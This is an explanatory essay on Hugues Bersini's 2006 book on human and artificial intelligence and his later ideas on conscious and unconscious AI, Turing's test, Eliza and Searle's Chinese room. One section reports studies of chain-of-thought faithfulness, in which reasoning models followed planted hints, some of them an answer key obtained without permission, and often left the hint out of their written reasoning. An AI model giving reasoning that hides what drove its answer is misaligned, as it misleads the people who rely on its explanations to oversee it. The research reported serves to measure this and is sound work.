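# Hugues Bersini's "De l'intelligence humaine à l'intelligence artificielle": its ideas and his later views on AI

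## The book, its author and the AI of 2006

*De l'intelligence humaine à l'intelligence artificielle* ("From human intelligence to artificial intelligence") is a French-language book by Hugues Bersini, a professor of computer science at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB). Ellipses, a Paris publisher best known for textbooks, published it, and the French national library (BnF) dates it to 2006 on its author page, *Hugues Bersini*. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that show intelligence, a definition that leaves open what intelligence is. Konieczny (2019) raises that problem at the start of an introductory lecture, *Intelligence artificielle*, and offers the human being as his example, and Bersini's title also starts from human intelligence.

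Bersini's official biography, IRIDIA's *Biography Hugues Bersini*, lists the book under "basic computer sciences", with a manual of object-oriented programming and a general introduction whose title means "Everything you always wanted to know about computing". It groups his books on complex systems separately. His home page, *Hugues Bersini*, divides his books in a similar way, into those that accompany his teaching, essays for readers who want to understand complex systems, and two that mix science with fiction. The intended reader was therefore probably a student or a curious beginner. An earlier version of the biography, ULB's *Hugues Bersini*, already groups the 2006 book with the computing introductions. That version lists nine French books, compared with fourteen in the current one, and describes a 2011 conference as upcoming. An annotated bibliography from a Moroccan university, UM6P's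 *Complexity*, calls the books he published just before and just after the 2006 book, on networks (2005) and on emergence (2007), "instructional".

Very little about the text itself is on public record. The library's author page gives no series, page count or ISBN, and no table of contents, publisher's description or review is available to show the book's structure or arguments. Bersini's views on human and artificial intelligence have to come from his papers and talks, which date from different times. Some of those ideas may well be in the book, since he was working on them before and after 2006, but that is an inference from its title and the dates of his work.

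Martial Mermillod later wrote a book with the same title, which is easy to confuse with Bersini's. The description of Mermillod's book opens with a revolution in AI over the past decade and then turns to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which became the dominant method in AI in the 2010s. Bersini's book came out before the 2010s.

### From human operators to immune systems

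Bersini, born in 1961, trained as an engineer and physicist. He took his first engineering degree at ULB in 1983, worked from 1984 to 1987 on a European grant at the Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, and received his doctorate in 1989. Although his later work is full of algorithms, he came to AI through the study of people operating machines. His thesis, *La modélisation cognitive dans l'étude des systèmes homme-machines* (Bersini, 1989), supervised by Jacques Devooght, dealt with the cognitive modelling of human-machine systems. A cognitive model describes how a person perceives, remembers and decides while running a machine, precisely enough for an engineer to work with. Judging by the venues listed in IRIDIA's *Publications & press*, his early articles appeared in volumes on accident sequences, human decision making and the control of industrial processes.

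After Ispra he joined IRIDIA, ULB's AI laboratory, which he now heads with Marco Dorigo, who is known for search methods modelled on ant colonies. Bersini has taught at the university since 1992. His research is broad even for the field, covering neural networks, industrial control, computational chemistry, chaos and the philosophy of science. Much of it concerns systems that adjust themselves. In fuzzy control, one of his specialities, an engineer writes rules with graded categories such as "rather hot" instead of the fixed threshold of an ordinary thermostat. A temperature can then count as hot to degree 0.7 and warm to degree 0.3, and the controller blends the responses from the two rules. Bersini also worked on adaptive versions, in which the controller tunes such settings from experience.

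The immune system, which has no central command, gave him another model. The body keeps producing new cells, and those that respond usefully to what they meet survive and multiply, which changes how the whole population behaves. An engineer can copy this process by treating each cell as a candidate solution to a problem and adding new candidates where the existing ones do poorly. A bibliography at the University of York, *Hugues Bersini*, lists a 1992 paper, "Immune Network and Adaptive Control", and a 1999 paper on what engineers might take from the way the immune network reorganises itself.

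Bersini wrote the earliest of this work with Francisco Varela, the Chilean biologist and cognitive scientist. The biography calls Varela one of his main scientific inspirations, and Bersini has organised several tributes to him. Varela held that a living being knows its world by acting in it, whereas the first generation of AI researchers had assumed, roughly, that the mind works chiefly by manipulating an inner description of the world. Bersini contributed to the first European Conference on Artificial Life, whose proceedings Varela edited with Paul Bourgine, and later co-organised the second. Artificial life is the attempt to reproduce the processes of living things in software or machines. A chapter by Bersini (1995) also appeared in the collection *Neural Networks and a New Artificial Intelligence*.

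Around the time of the book, Bersini also worked on emergence. He published a paper in 2006 on how to formalise it, listed in Philosophie.ch's *Hugues Bersini*, and gave a public lecture on it in a Brussels series honouring the chemist Ilya Prigogine. A blog post by an audience member, *What is Emergence?* (2007), defines emergent properties as those that the parts of a system lack and that come from their interactions, such as the colour and temperature of a lump of gold, which a single gold atom doesn't have. The definition is in the blogger's words, and the blogger credits the gold example to the physicist Phil Anderson. Bersini may not have accepted that example, since in 2012 he published a paper titled "Emergent Phenomena Belong Only to Biology". The general idea still matters for AI, because a neural network can recognise a face although no single unit in it can.

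He has stayed involved in practical work since then. According to his FARI profile, *Hugues Bersini*, he led the creation of FARI, a Brussels institute that works on public matters such as mobility and access to schools.

### Rules, networks and training

For much of AI's history, some researchers wanted to write useful programs, others wanted to explain the human mind by building working models of it, and many wanted both. Rialle (1996), in *L'intelligence artificielle et sa place dans les sciences de la cognition*, described AI and the cognitive sciences as very closely tied, but acknowledged that many AI researchers did not see themselves as studying cognition. Bersini, who wrote his thesis on human operators, shared both aims.

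Symbolic AI, the older approach, consists of programs that draw conclusions from rules and facts written down by people. For example, a program for diagnosing a car that will not start might have two rules supplied by a mechanic: if the headlights are dim, the battery is weak; if the battery is weak, charge it. Its list of facts at first contains only "the headlights are dim". The program compares the condition of each rule with the list. The first rule applies, so the program adds "the battery is weak" to the list. That new fact satisfies the second rule, so the program advises charging the battery. It stops when no rule adds anything further. Anyone can see why it gave this advice by looking at the two rules it used.

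However, somebody has to supply the rules, and a serious program may need thousands. Worse, people cannot state the rules for many of the things they do best. A mechanic can explain how to test a battery, but he cannot tell a programmer anything useful about how he recognises his sister in a crowd.

Neural networks get round this by learning from examples. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and each connection has a strength, or weight. A unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through and adds up the results:

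output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant added to the total, and f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. Without a nonlinear f, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer.

Training sets the weights. Without b and f, a single unit with inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.2 and 0.4 outputs 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.6. The training procedure changes each weight by a small fraction of the error times the input on that connection. With a fraction of one tenth, the first weight goes up by 0.06 and the second by 0.03, and the same example now produces 0.475, which is closer to 1. The procedure repeats this step over thousands or millions of examples until the errors are small. If all goes well, the network also gives good answers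 to new cases.

A network with several layers of units is harder to train because the examples give the correct output only for the last layer. Backpropagation, a method that became popular in 1986, solves this problem with calculus. It works backwards from the final error, computes how much a small change in each earlier weight would have altered that error, and then adjusts every weight accordingly.

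Reinforcement learning can be used when nobody has the right answers. A program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher scores. Bersini co-organised three European workshops on this method between 1995 and 1997, when it was a small field.

A trained network performs its task using a long list of weights. People call it a black box because nobody can read a reason from those weights the way they can from a rule. Bersini draws a similar contrast between conscious AI, which follows explicit steps taken from human expertise, and unconscious AI, which learns a task without them.

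### What machines could do then

AI had produced some impressive results by 2006. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that engineers and chess masters had tuned together. In October 2005 a driverless car from Stanford University won a 132-mile desert race set up by the American defence research agency, finishing in just under seven hours. In the first race, the year before, the best vehicle had travelled a little over seven miles. Neural networks were also already in commercial use, reading the handwritten amounts on bank cheques.

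AI programs of the time failed at things a small child finds easy. In 2007 Microsoft researchers proposed to keep automated programs off websites by asking visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs, which made sense because computers were so bad at it. Programs also could not hold a sensible conversation on an open subject. Good amateurs beat the best programs at the board game Go, which has too many possible moves for the kind of search that Deep Blue relied on. Of the four systems that Konieczny's lecture lists as having surpassed people, only Deep Blue, in 1997, predates Bersini's book. The others are Watson at a television quiz in 2011, AlphaGo at Go in 2016 and Libratus at poker in 2017.

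In 2006, some researchers in France and elsewhere specialised in neural networks. Bennani (2006) edited *Apprentissage connexionniste*, a 361-page volume on how such networks learn. But much of the field had moved to other statistical methods that were easier to train and analyse. Networks with many layers were especially hard to train because the corrections that backpropagation computes tended to shrink as they passed from layer to layer, until the earliest layers hardly changed. That year, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time. Their method revived interest among researchers, though the general public had no reason to notice it.

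The turn came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network in a yearly contest in which programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Allowed five guesses per picture, the network missed the right category for about 15% of the pictures, and the runner-up for about 26%. Backpropagation was by then a quarter of a century old, but Krizhevsky and his colleagues had more than a million labelled photographs, graphics chips fast enough to train on them, and some improvements in technique, all of which earlier researchers had lacked. Within a few years most work on image and speech recognition had switched to deep learning.

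AlphaGo combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, so the older approach to playing games remained in use, and Libratus won at poker without deep learning. Bersini teaches both search and learning. The subtitle of his textbook with Hasselmann, *L'intelligence artificielle en pratique avec Python* (2021), translates as "Search, optimisation, learning".

Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, came next and became familiar to the public with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The following spring, Bersini toured four French cities with a talk on AI for business audiences. In *Retour vers demain*, Bersini (2023) began the talk with the mathematician Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether a machine could pass for a human being in conversation. Bersini doubts that the new systems understand what they write, but he has used them in his research.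 A database of computer scientists' publications (*Hugues Bersini*) lists him as a co-author of a January 2025 paper on how language models outperform traditional software at reading historical records, including handwritten ones.

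## Conscious and unconscious processing in people and machines

Bersini's labels for the two kinds of AI come from psychology. People do some mental work, such as tying a shoelace, automatically and find it hard to put into words. They do other work, such as filling in a tax form, one step at a time, and can usually say what each step was for. In *The two AI*, slides for an event of the Belgian research network Belnet, Bersini (2017) sorted AI programs by the same distinction. He gave fuller definitions in his 2023 talk.

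In 2023, Bersini defined an unconscious AI as one with no rules and no explicit statement of human expertise, whose task nobody has divided into parts. It learns from huge numbers of examples of what people have done or by trial and error, and it becomes more complicated and opaque as it learns. A conscious AI depends on human expertise. Its programmers divide the task into a sequence of steps so that they can apply that expertise where it is needed, and people can still largely follow what the finished program does. Neither label implies that a program feels anything.

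Bersini's slides list "brute force" under both conscious and unconscious AI, so the amount of computation does not distinguish them. Human knowledge guides this brute force in conscious AI, while in unconscious AI it is blind. By that criterion, Deep Blue belongs with conscious AI because chess masters helped tune its scoring formula.

Bersini also thinks the rivalry is as old as the field. His slides pair the General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, with the perceptron, an early neural network, and the expert systems of the 1980s with that decade's revival of neural networks. For the 1990s, he puts artificial life, his own field, on the unconscious side. In the talk, he places the General Problem Solver at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. This is slightly too early, since the program's creators brought its predecessor, the Logic Theorist, to the workshop, but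 both camps were present.

### Tic-tac-toe, driving and translation

The slides illustrate the distinction with three tasks. For tic-tac-toe, Bersini contrasts a program that thinks about the position with one that only finds out whether it has won or lost. The position below, which is not his, shows how the two would differ. X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. The numbers mark the empty squares.

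```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

A rule-based program looks ahead. If O takes corner 3, it threatens to complete the diagonal at 7, so X has to block there. But X then holds three corners and threatens to win at both 4 and 8. O can block only one, so it loses. If O takes an edge instead, say 2, it threatens to win at 8 and X again has to block. The block gives X only one threat, at 7, which O can answer, and with sensible play the game is a draw. The program follows a rule such as "never let the opponent make two threats at once", and it can print that rule as its reason for choosing the edge.

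A learning player has no such rule. It keeps a value for each move, starting at 0.5, and after every game it shifts the value of the move it made by a tenth of the gap between that value and the result. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (result − old value)

Against a competent opponent, the learner loses all three games in which it plays corner 3, and the value of that move falls to 0.45, then 0.405, then 0.3645. Three losses with corner 7 lower that corner's value by the same amount. The edges lead to draws, which leave their values at 0.5. The learner then takes an edge, as the rule-based player did in its first game, but only because 0.5 is more than 0.3645. Its values also depend on whom it has played. Against a beginner who overlooks the double threat, playing a corner might win, and one win would raise that corner's value from 0.5 to 0.55.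 The programmer could spare the learner three losses by telling it that the two corners are mirror images, but that would be a small piece of explicit human expertise.

For driving, Bersini's slide shows a few lines of control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system close to a desired state. Let x be the state of the car, such as its distance from the middle of the lane, and u the controls. The equation dx/dt = F(x, u) describes how the state changes under those controls, and y = G(x) describes what the sensors measure. The engineer looks for the controls that minimise total deviation and effort over time, usually adding up their squares so that deviations to the left and right don't cancel out. The solution is a formula, u* = K(x, t), that gives the best control for each state at each moment. If K gives two degrees of steering per metre of deviation, a car half a metre too far to the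 right steers one degree to the left.

Bersini classes this as AI that "learns and performs", which is a little odd, because engineers often derive F from the laws of physics. Like a trained network, though, such a controller goes straight from situation to response, with no reasoning in between. His 2023 example, a program that drives by copying many human drivers, fits his definition better. The adaptive fuzzy controllers he used to work on fall somewhere between the two kinds, since an engineer writes their rules and experience tunes them.

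The translation example is a joke based on *Le train sifflera trois fois* ("The train will whistle three times"), the French title of the western *High Noon*. An *arrière-train* is an animal's hindquarters, and Bersini's French sentence predicts what will happen to the speaker's hindquarters after a plate of beans. On the conscious side, he shows part of a grammatical analysis, which splits the sentence into noun phrase, adjective and verb. A translation program of this kind would look up the words and rebuild the structure in English by rule. On the unconscious side, he shows the output of a program that has learned from examples: "my hindquarters whistle three times". The English is fluent, but it loses the future tense and the reference to the film. The grammatical analysis would have kept the tense but not the joke, because nothing in a parse of the sentence refers to a western, and somebody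 would have had to add that fact by hand.

### What interrupts a habit

Bersini says this psychological distinction is very well known and appears in first-year textbooks. He notes that Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, made it famous as System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when someone recognises an angry face. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24 without a calculator.

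The comparison is helpful but loose, because Kahneman's two systems belong to one person and pass work to each other, whereas Bersini's two kinds of AI are mostly separate programs built by rival groups of engineers. Unlike the tic-tac-toe learner, people also acquire many of their automatic skills by first consciously following instructions. A learner driver, for example, recites "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" and a year later does it without thinking.

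Bersini is most interested in the opposite shift, when a person drops out of automatic behaviour and starts to think. He draws on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain it. In Heidegger's well-known example, a carpenter pays no attention to his hammer while the work goes well, and notices it as an object only when it breaks or goes missing. Bersini calls such events breakdowns (*ruptures* in French). They trigger conscious deliberation about how to get round the obstacle.

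Bersini had been thinking about this for decades. His slides cite his paper "Before and after breakdowns", from the 1990 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. His unpublished doctoral thesis on human-machine systems, from a year earlier, is a likely source of the idea, although only its subject and date suggest this. Industrial plant operators spend most of their time on routine work, but when an alarm goes off they have to work out what is happening. In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer in the same field, had already distinguished practised skill and rule-following from the reasoning that operators use when no known rule fits.

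The 1990 paper appears on a slide headed "My first AI book", a heading that probably refers to the first AI book Bersini read rather than one he wrote. In the 2023 talk he recalled that book, one of the earliest on AI available in French, which used Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain why conscious AI could not get a grip on the world without a body. He did not name it, but the description fits Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*. However, Bersini said he had read the book more than forty years earlier, and the French translation of Dreyfus came out in 1984, only 39 years before the talk.

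The slides name six kinds of human breakdown without describing them. The everyday examples here are not Bersini's:

- Multiple paths: a cyclist on her usual way home finds that a new bridge has opened, and has to choose between two routes.
- No script: a traveller in a foreign bathhouse has no idea whether to pay, undress or wash first.
- Sequence obstacle: a cook halfway through a cake discovers that there are no eggs.
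- Expectation failure: someone presses a light switch and the room stays dark.
- Absolute surprise: a deer walks into the supermarket.
- Anticipated risk: a pedestrian sees ice on the pavement ahead and slows down.

An expectation failure contradicts what someone expected, as when a person presses a switch and the light doesn't come on. An absolute surprise involves no prior expectation either way, as when shoppers encounter a deer. Anticipated risk differs from the other cases because nothing has gone wrong yet.

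Two of the terms were common in the symbolic AI of the time. A script was a stored sequence of events, such as ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant, that helped a program follow a story. Some researchers used expectation failure as a cue for learning. When a plan unexpectedly failed, their program tried to identify which part of its decision-making had caused the failure and changed that part. So conscious AI had, at least in principle, its own way of dealing with breakdowns.

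### Bersini's paradox

People switch from unconscious to conscious processing when a problem is complex or new. If their usual method fails, they simplify the problem, break it into parts or look for a similar case. Bersini observed that AI has moved in the opposite direction. When a task became too complex, engineers abandoned explicit rules, which they had come to see as biased and inadequate, and relied on machine learning instead. One of his last slides in 2017 presents this contrast under the heading "Paradoxe".

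His explanation is that machine learning is meant to prevent breakdowns. A person who has met a situation ten thousand times doesn't need to stop and think about it, and a program can go through more situations in training than anyone could in a lifetime. Go, which Bersini also used as an example, shows why this appealed to engineers. Strong players cannot express most of their judgement as rules, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo on their games and then had it play against itself.

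The paradox arises partly from comparing different things. The person deliberates during a task, while the engineer consciously chooses a method before the program starts. Complex tasks are also not always novel. Recognising faces is very complex, but programs can learn to do it well because there are plenty of examples. Training helps least in truly novel situations, which resemble none of the examples.

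AlphaGo's one defeat in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, is an example of a breakdown that did not trigger deliberation. In the fourth game, AlphaGo had rated Lee's move 78 as extremely unlikely for a human player, and it responded badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that the program's estimate of its winning chances was still about 70% at that point and collapsed only around move 87. A human professional would have stopped after such a surprise to reassess the whole position, but AlphaGo continued with the same procedure it used for every move.

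### Language models that write out their reasoning

Language models are a harder test of the distinction than Go programs, because they learn in both of the ways Bersini ascribes to unconscious AI. They first learn to predict human writing. Developers then train many of them further by trial and error, rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems without writing down rules for solving them.

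Yet the models trained in this way, known as reasoning models, write out long chains of steps before they answer. Given 17 × 24, such a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Writing helps because each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one, so later steps can use earlier results. Without the written steps, the network has to get from question to answer in a fixed number of layers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models reasoned at greater length as such training went on, and that it began to recheck earlier steps, which nobody had programmed it to do.

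Bersini's list for conscious AI includes sequence, inference and the decomposition of problems, all of which reasoning models have acquired through learning. Each of his two labels covers both where a program's skill comes from and how it does its task. In 2017 it was reasonable to suppose that these two things went together, but in reasoning models they do not. These models also weaken the paradox, since they, like people, now tend to write out more steps when a problem is harder.

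These models can keep working through quite long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The testers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve for each AI system that predicts its chance of success from that human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, and the system may finish much faster. In METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For an update in November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model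 capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the models were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Longer software tasks are more likely to include missing files, failed tests and other obstacles of the kind on Bersini's list, so a model that completes long tasks must have some way of recovering from them.

Results are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, though, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Breakdowns may partly explain these weaker results. A crashing program gives both the model and the training procedure a clear sign of failure, but a dull research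 idea looks much like a good one for months.

All this assumes that the written steps show how the model reached its answer, but they may not. The rule-based tic-tac-toe player prints the rule it used, whereas a language model could produce an answer first and write a justification afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for written reasoning to be faithful. The reasoning must contain enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), it must include everything in the question that affected the answer (completeness), and the model must use it (necessity).

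The usual experiment plants a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning is complete. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, most of which anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without help and then again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. One hint reported the opinion of a Stanford professor, another told the model that it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, and a third offered an answer key obtained without permission. If a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted it as influenced by the hint, and another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

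There were 10,276 such switches, about a third of the runs with a written hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and size explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| Hint | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
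| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% |
| The answer expected by the automatic grader | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same cases, which searched for key phrases before consulting other models, gave 82.6% overall. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the 12 models, Young found 74.8% where an earlier study had found 39%. He attributed the difference to his more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible changes to the model. The newest models he tested date from early 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of December. It is safer to conclude that written reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer than to rely on any particular rate.

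*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look harder for evidence for option C, and that evidence decides its answer. The written argument is incomplete, but it did produce the answer. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint in a final check when the hint had no influence on its reasoning.

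People would not do well on this test themselves. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have made any difference.

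## Performance, understanding and explanation

The shoppers gave sensible reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, and anyone who heard only their answers would have believed them. Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence also relies only on answers. In his 2023 talk, Bersini complained that Turing had proposed a performance without saying how a machine was supposed to achieve it. Starting from that complaint, he argued that good conversation does not prove intelligence and that good prediction is not science unless somebody can explain it.

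### What a conversation can prove

The argument about conversation has three premises:

1. Turing's test judges a machine only by its side of a conversation.
2. A very simple program could do well enough to pass.
3. Nobody would call such a program intelligent.

If all three are true, a machine can pass the test without being intelligent.

The first premise represents Turing fairly. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

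In 2025, about 75 years after Alan Turing proposed his test, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who used slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

For the second premise, Bersini used Eliza, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes how it worked. Eliza looks for key words and responds to the one with the highest rank. "Father" outranks "everybody", so if a patient types that her father is afraid of everybody, she gets a stock question about her father. The program also swaps "you" and "I", so it can turn a statement into a question. It stores remarks containing "my" and returns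 to one when a later message has no key word. If all this fails, it picks from a list of all-purpose replies.

Bersini said that Eliza passed Turing's test, though in the peculiar setting of a therapist's office. That is too generous, because Eliza's users were not trying to tell it apart from a person. Block noted that it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges took Eliza for the human 23% of the time.

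Bersini's other example is an imaginary server that holds every conversation people have ever had by text message or on social networks. For each message it receives, a program finds the reply that people have most often given. "How are you?" gets "Not bad, and you?", and an invitation to the cinema gets "Good idea, which film?". Bersini admitted that a question about today's date or the weather would expose the trick, as would a second question on the same subject. The program might say that it has a brother, because most people do, and two messages later say that it is an only child.

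To stay consistent, it would have to look up the whole conversation so far, and Block's paper describes a machine that does this. A large team of programmers lists every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until someone finds out that he is relaying each one's moves to the other.

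The table would be too large to build. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are nonsense, but even the meaningful ones would produce too many conversations. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of that length, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is a good answer to philosophers who define intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too.

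It is a poor guide to actual programs, however. A language model with only 10¹² weights can respond sensibly to a request that nobody has made before, so it must be combining what it has learned in some general way. Block himself expected that an intelligent machine, if anyone built one, would have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he said that its intelligence would then be its own.

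Some philosophers reject the lesson Block drew from his imaginary machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its use of language, so we needn't appeal to what happens inside it. But even if Block is right, the argument about conversation shows only that passing the test isn't proof of intelligence. To conclude that language models lack intelligence, Bersini also needs the premise that they work much as Eliza or the table does. He came close to asserting this when he called deep learning an obese parrot obsessed with plagiarism.

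### The man in the room

John Searle's Chinese room could supply the missing premise, because it is an argument about every program. In Bersini's version, a traveller who knows no Chinese is in a prison cell in China, and his neighbour pushes messages under the door. The traveller has an enormous manual with Chinese phrases on the left-hand pages and replies on the right. He copies out the matching replies, and the neighbour is delighted, believing that the traveller speaks Chinese.

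This manual is another table of replies, so it has the same problem of size. In the original version, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), the man has rules in English for relating one set of Chinese symbols to another. That version is harder to dismiss, because rules can be compact and still cover endless new messages. They could even be the instructions for running a modern language model, although the man would need an absurd amount of time to follow them. He would produce good Chinese without understanding a word of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

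The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, with its rules and records, may understand Chinese. Thibaut Giraud, a French philosopher, defends this reply in a 2025 book on language models. According to Anselin's summary in *Robots parleurs*, Giraud argues that Searle concentrates on one cog and ignores the machine. Searle had already answered this objection by saying that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. Defenders of the reply can answer that the man would be running a process without access to what it understands, much as people have no access to the work of their own nerve cells.

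Neither side can settle this with an experiment, because they disagree about what would count as understanding. Bersini reports Searle as saying that understanding comes from experience, from having a body and living in the world. This view is closer to Heidegger and Varela than to Searle, who located understanding in the causal powers of the brain. Searle considered putting the room inside a robot with cameras and limbs, and said it would make no difference because the man would just receive more symbols. If Bersini is right about the body, a robot that learned from its own experience might come to understand something, whereas for Searle running a program would not be enough.

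Experiments can test the narrower claim that these programs only match words with other words. Anselin describes a language model trained only on written records of chess games. The activity of some of its artificial neurons depended on whether a piece stood on a particular square. When researchers altered that activity, the model's next moves changed as if the piece were gone. So the model kept track of the position and used it to choose its moves, which neither Eliza nor a table of replies does. This is more than parroting, although Searle could still call it symbol manipulation.

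### Software as an artist

Bersini has also written a book about whether AI can produce authentic artists. According to a description reproduced by the bookseller Readzis, AI will not soon join the ranks of artists if people go on denying that software can have an emotional life, first-person experience, roots in a society and a project that matters more than life itself. The 2023 talk includes the example of a network trained on every Beatles song that composes a new one without any grasp of their genius.

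Turing had dealt with a similar objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks either. He suggested questioning the machine about its poem, as an examiner does to find out whether a student has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion". The examiner might ask why the poet compared his beloved to a summer's day and not a spring day, and a good answer would be that "spring" doesn't scan.

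Such questions can reveal whether a program has some command of metre and meaning, but not whether it felt anything, which they were never meant to test. Bersini's claim concerns the maker, so blind comparisons of songs or paintings can't refute it, and it is hard to test for the same reason. His other two conditions are less mysterious, since a society could give software a social role, and a program could pursue a project for years, whether or not it felt anything.

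### The physicist who only films

The argument about science is that a science has to explain its subject as well as predict it, and a trained network predicts without setting out any concepts or chain of causes. So even very accurate prediction does not make the network a scientific account of anything.

Bersini illustrated this with a physicist whose only contribution is to install very precise cameras everywhere. The physicist records everything and trains a deep network to predict the next images from the previous ones. The predictions might be perfect, but Bersini asked what physics would have gained. Newton's law of gravity describes the motion of both apples and moons with one short formula, and it lets people calculate what would happen if the Moon were twice as heavy. A network trained on the recordings, which contain no such case, might extrapolate correctly, but nobody would know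 why, or when to stop trusting it.

Bersini attributed the underlying objection to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. By his account, they thought AI researchers had come to care too much about results and too little about how a program reaches them. A program that translates by drawing on millions of earlier translations does not explain how people translate. Bersini did not mind this lack of explanation in board games, but he thought linguists were right to regret it. He also said the translations were dry and lacked nuance, a flaw that better programs can fix without explaining how people translate.

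The objection matters more to a researcher who wants to explain the mind than to one who wants to write useful programs. Andler and Khamassi explain in *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025) that a substitute for human intelligence is enough for useful programs. Saccharin, similarly, sweetens tea without being sugar. Someone making a substitute does not need a theory of the mind. Chomsky wanted a theory of human language, so a substitute was irrelevant to him.

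Bersini also warned against thinking that a program becomes objective when it learns from raw data. Programmers who write rules by hand put their own biases into them, but training often just moves the bias into the examples, where people may not notice it. Suppose a program translates "the nurse" into French, which requires a choice between the masculine *infirmier* and the feminine *infirmière*, and 90 of 100 training examples use the feminine. A program that always chooses the likeliest word will write *infirmière* every time. Bersini said that a trained network is an image of its data, but this program would exaggerate the data, turning 90% into 100%.

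### Laws built in by hand

His remedy is to give the network what people already know. He asked why a network should rediscover grammar, or Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance in a circuit. He accepted that some rules are too statistical or too complicated to write down and are better learned. Networks can also learn how real circuits differ from the ideal law, but he expected them to learn this better if the law was already built in.

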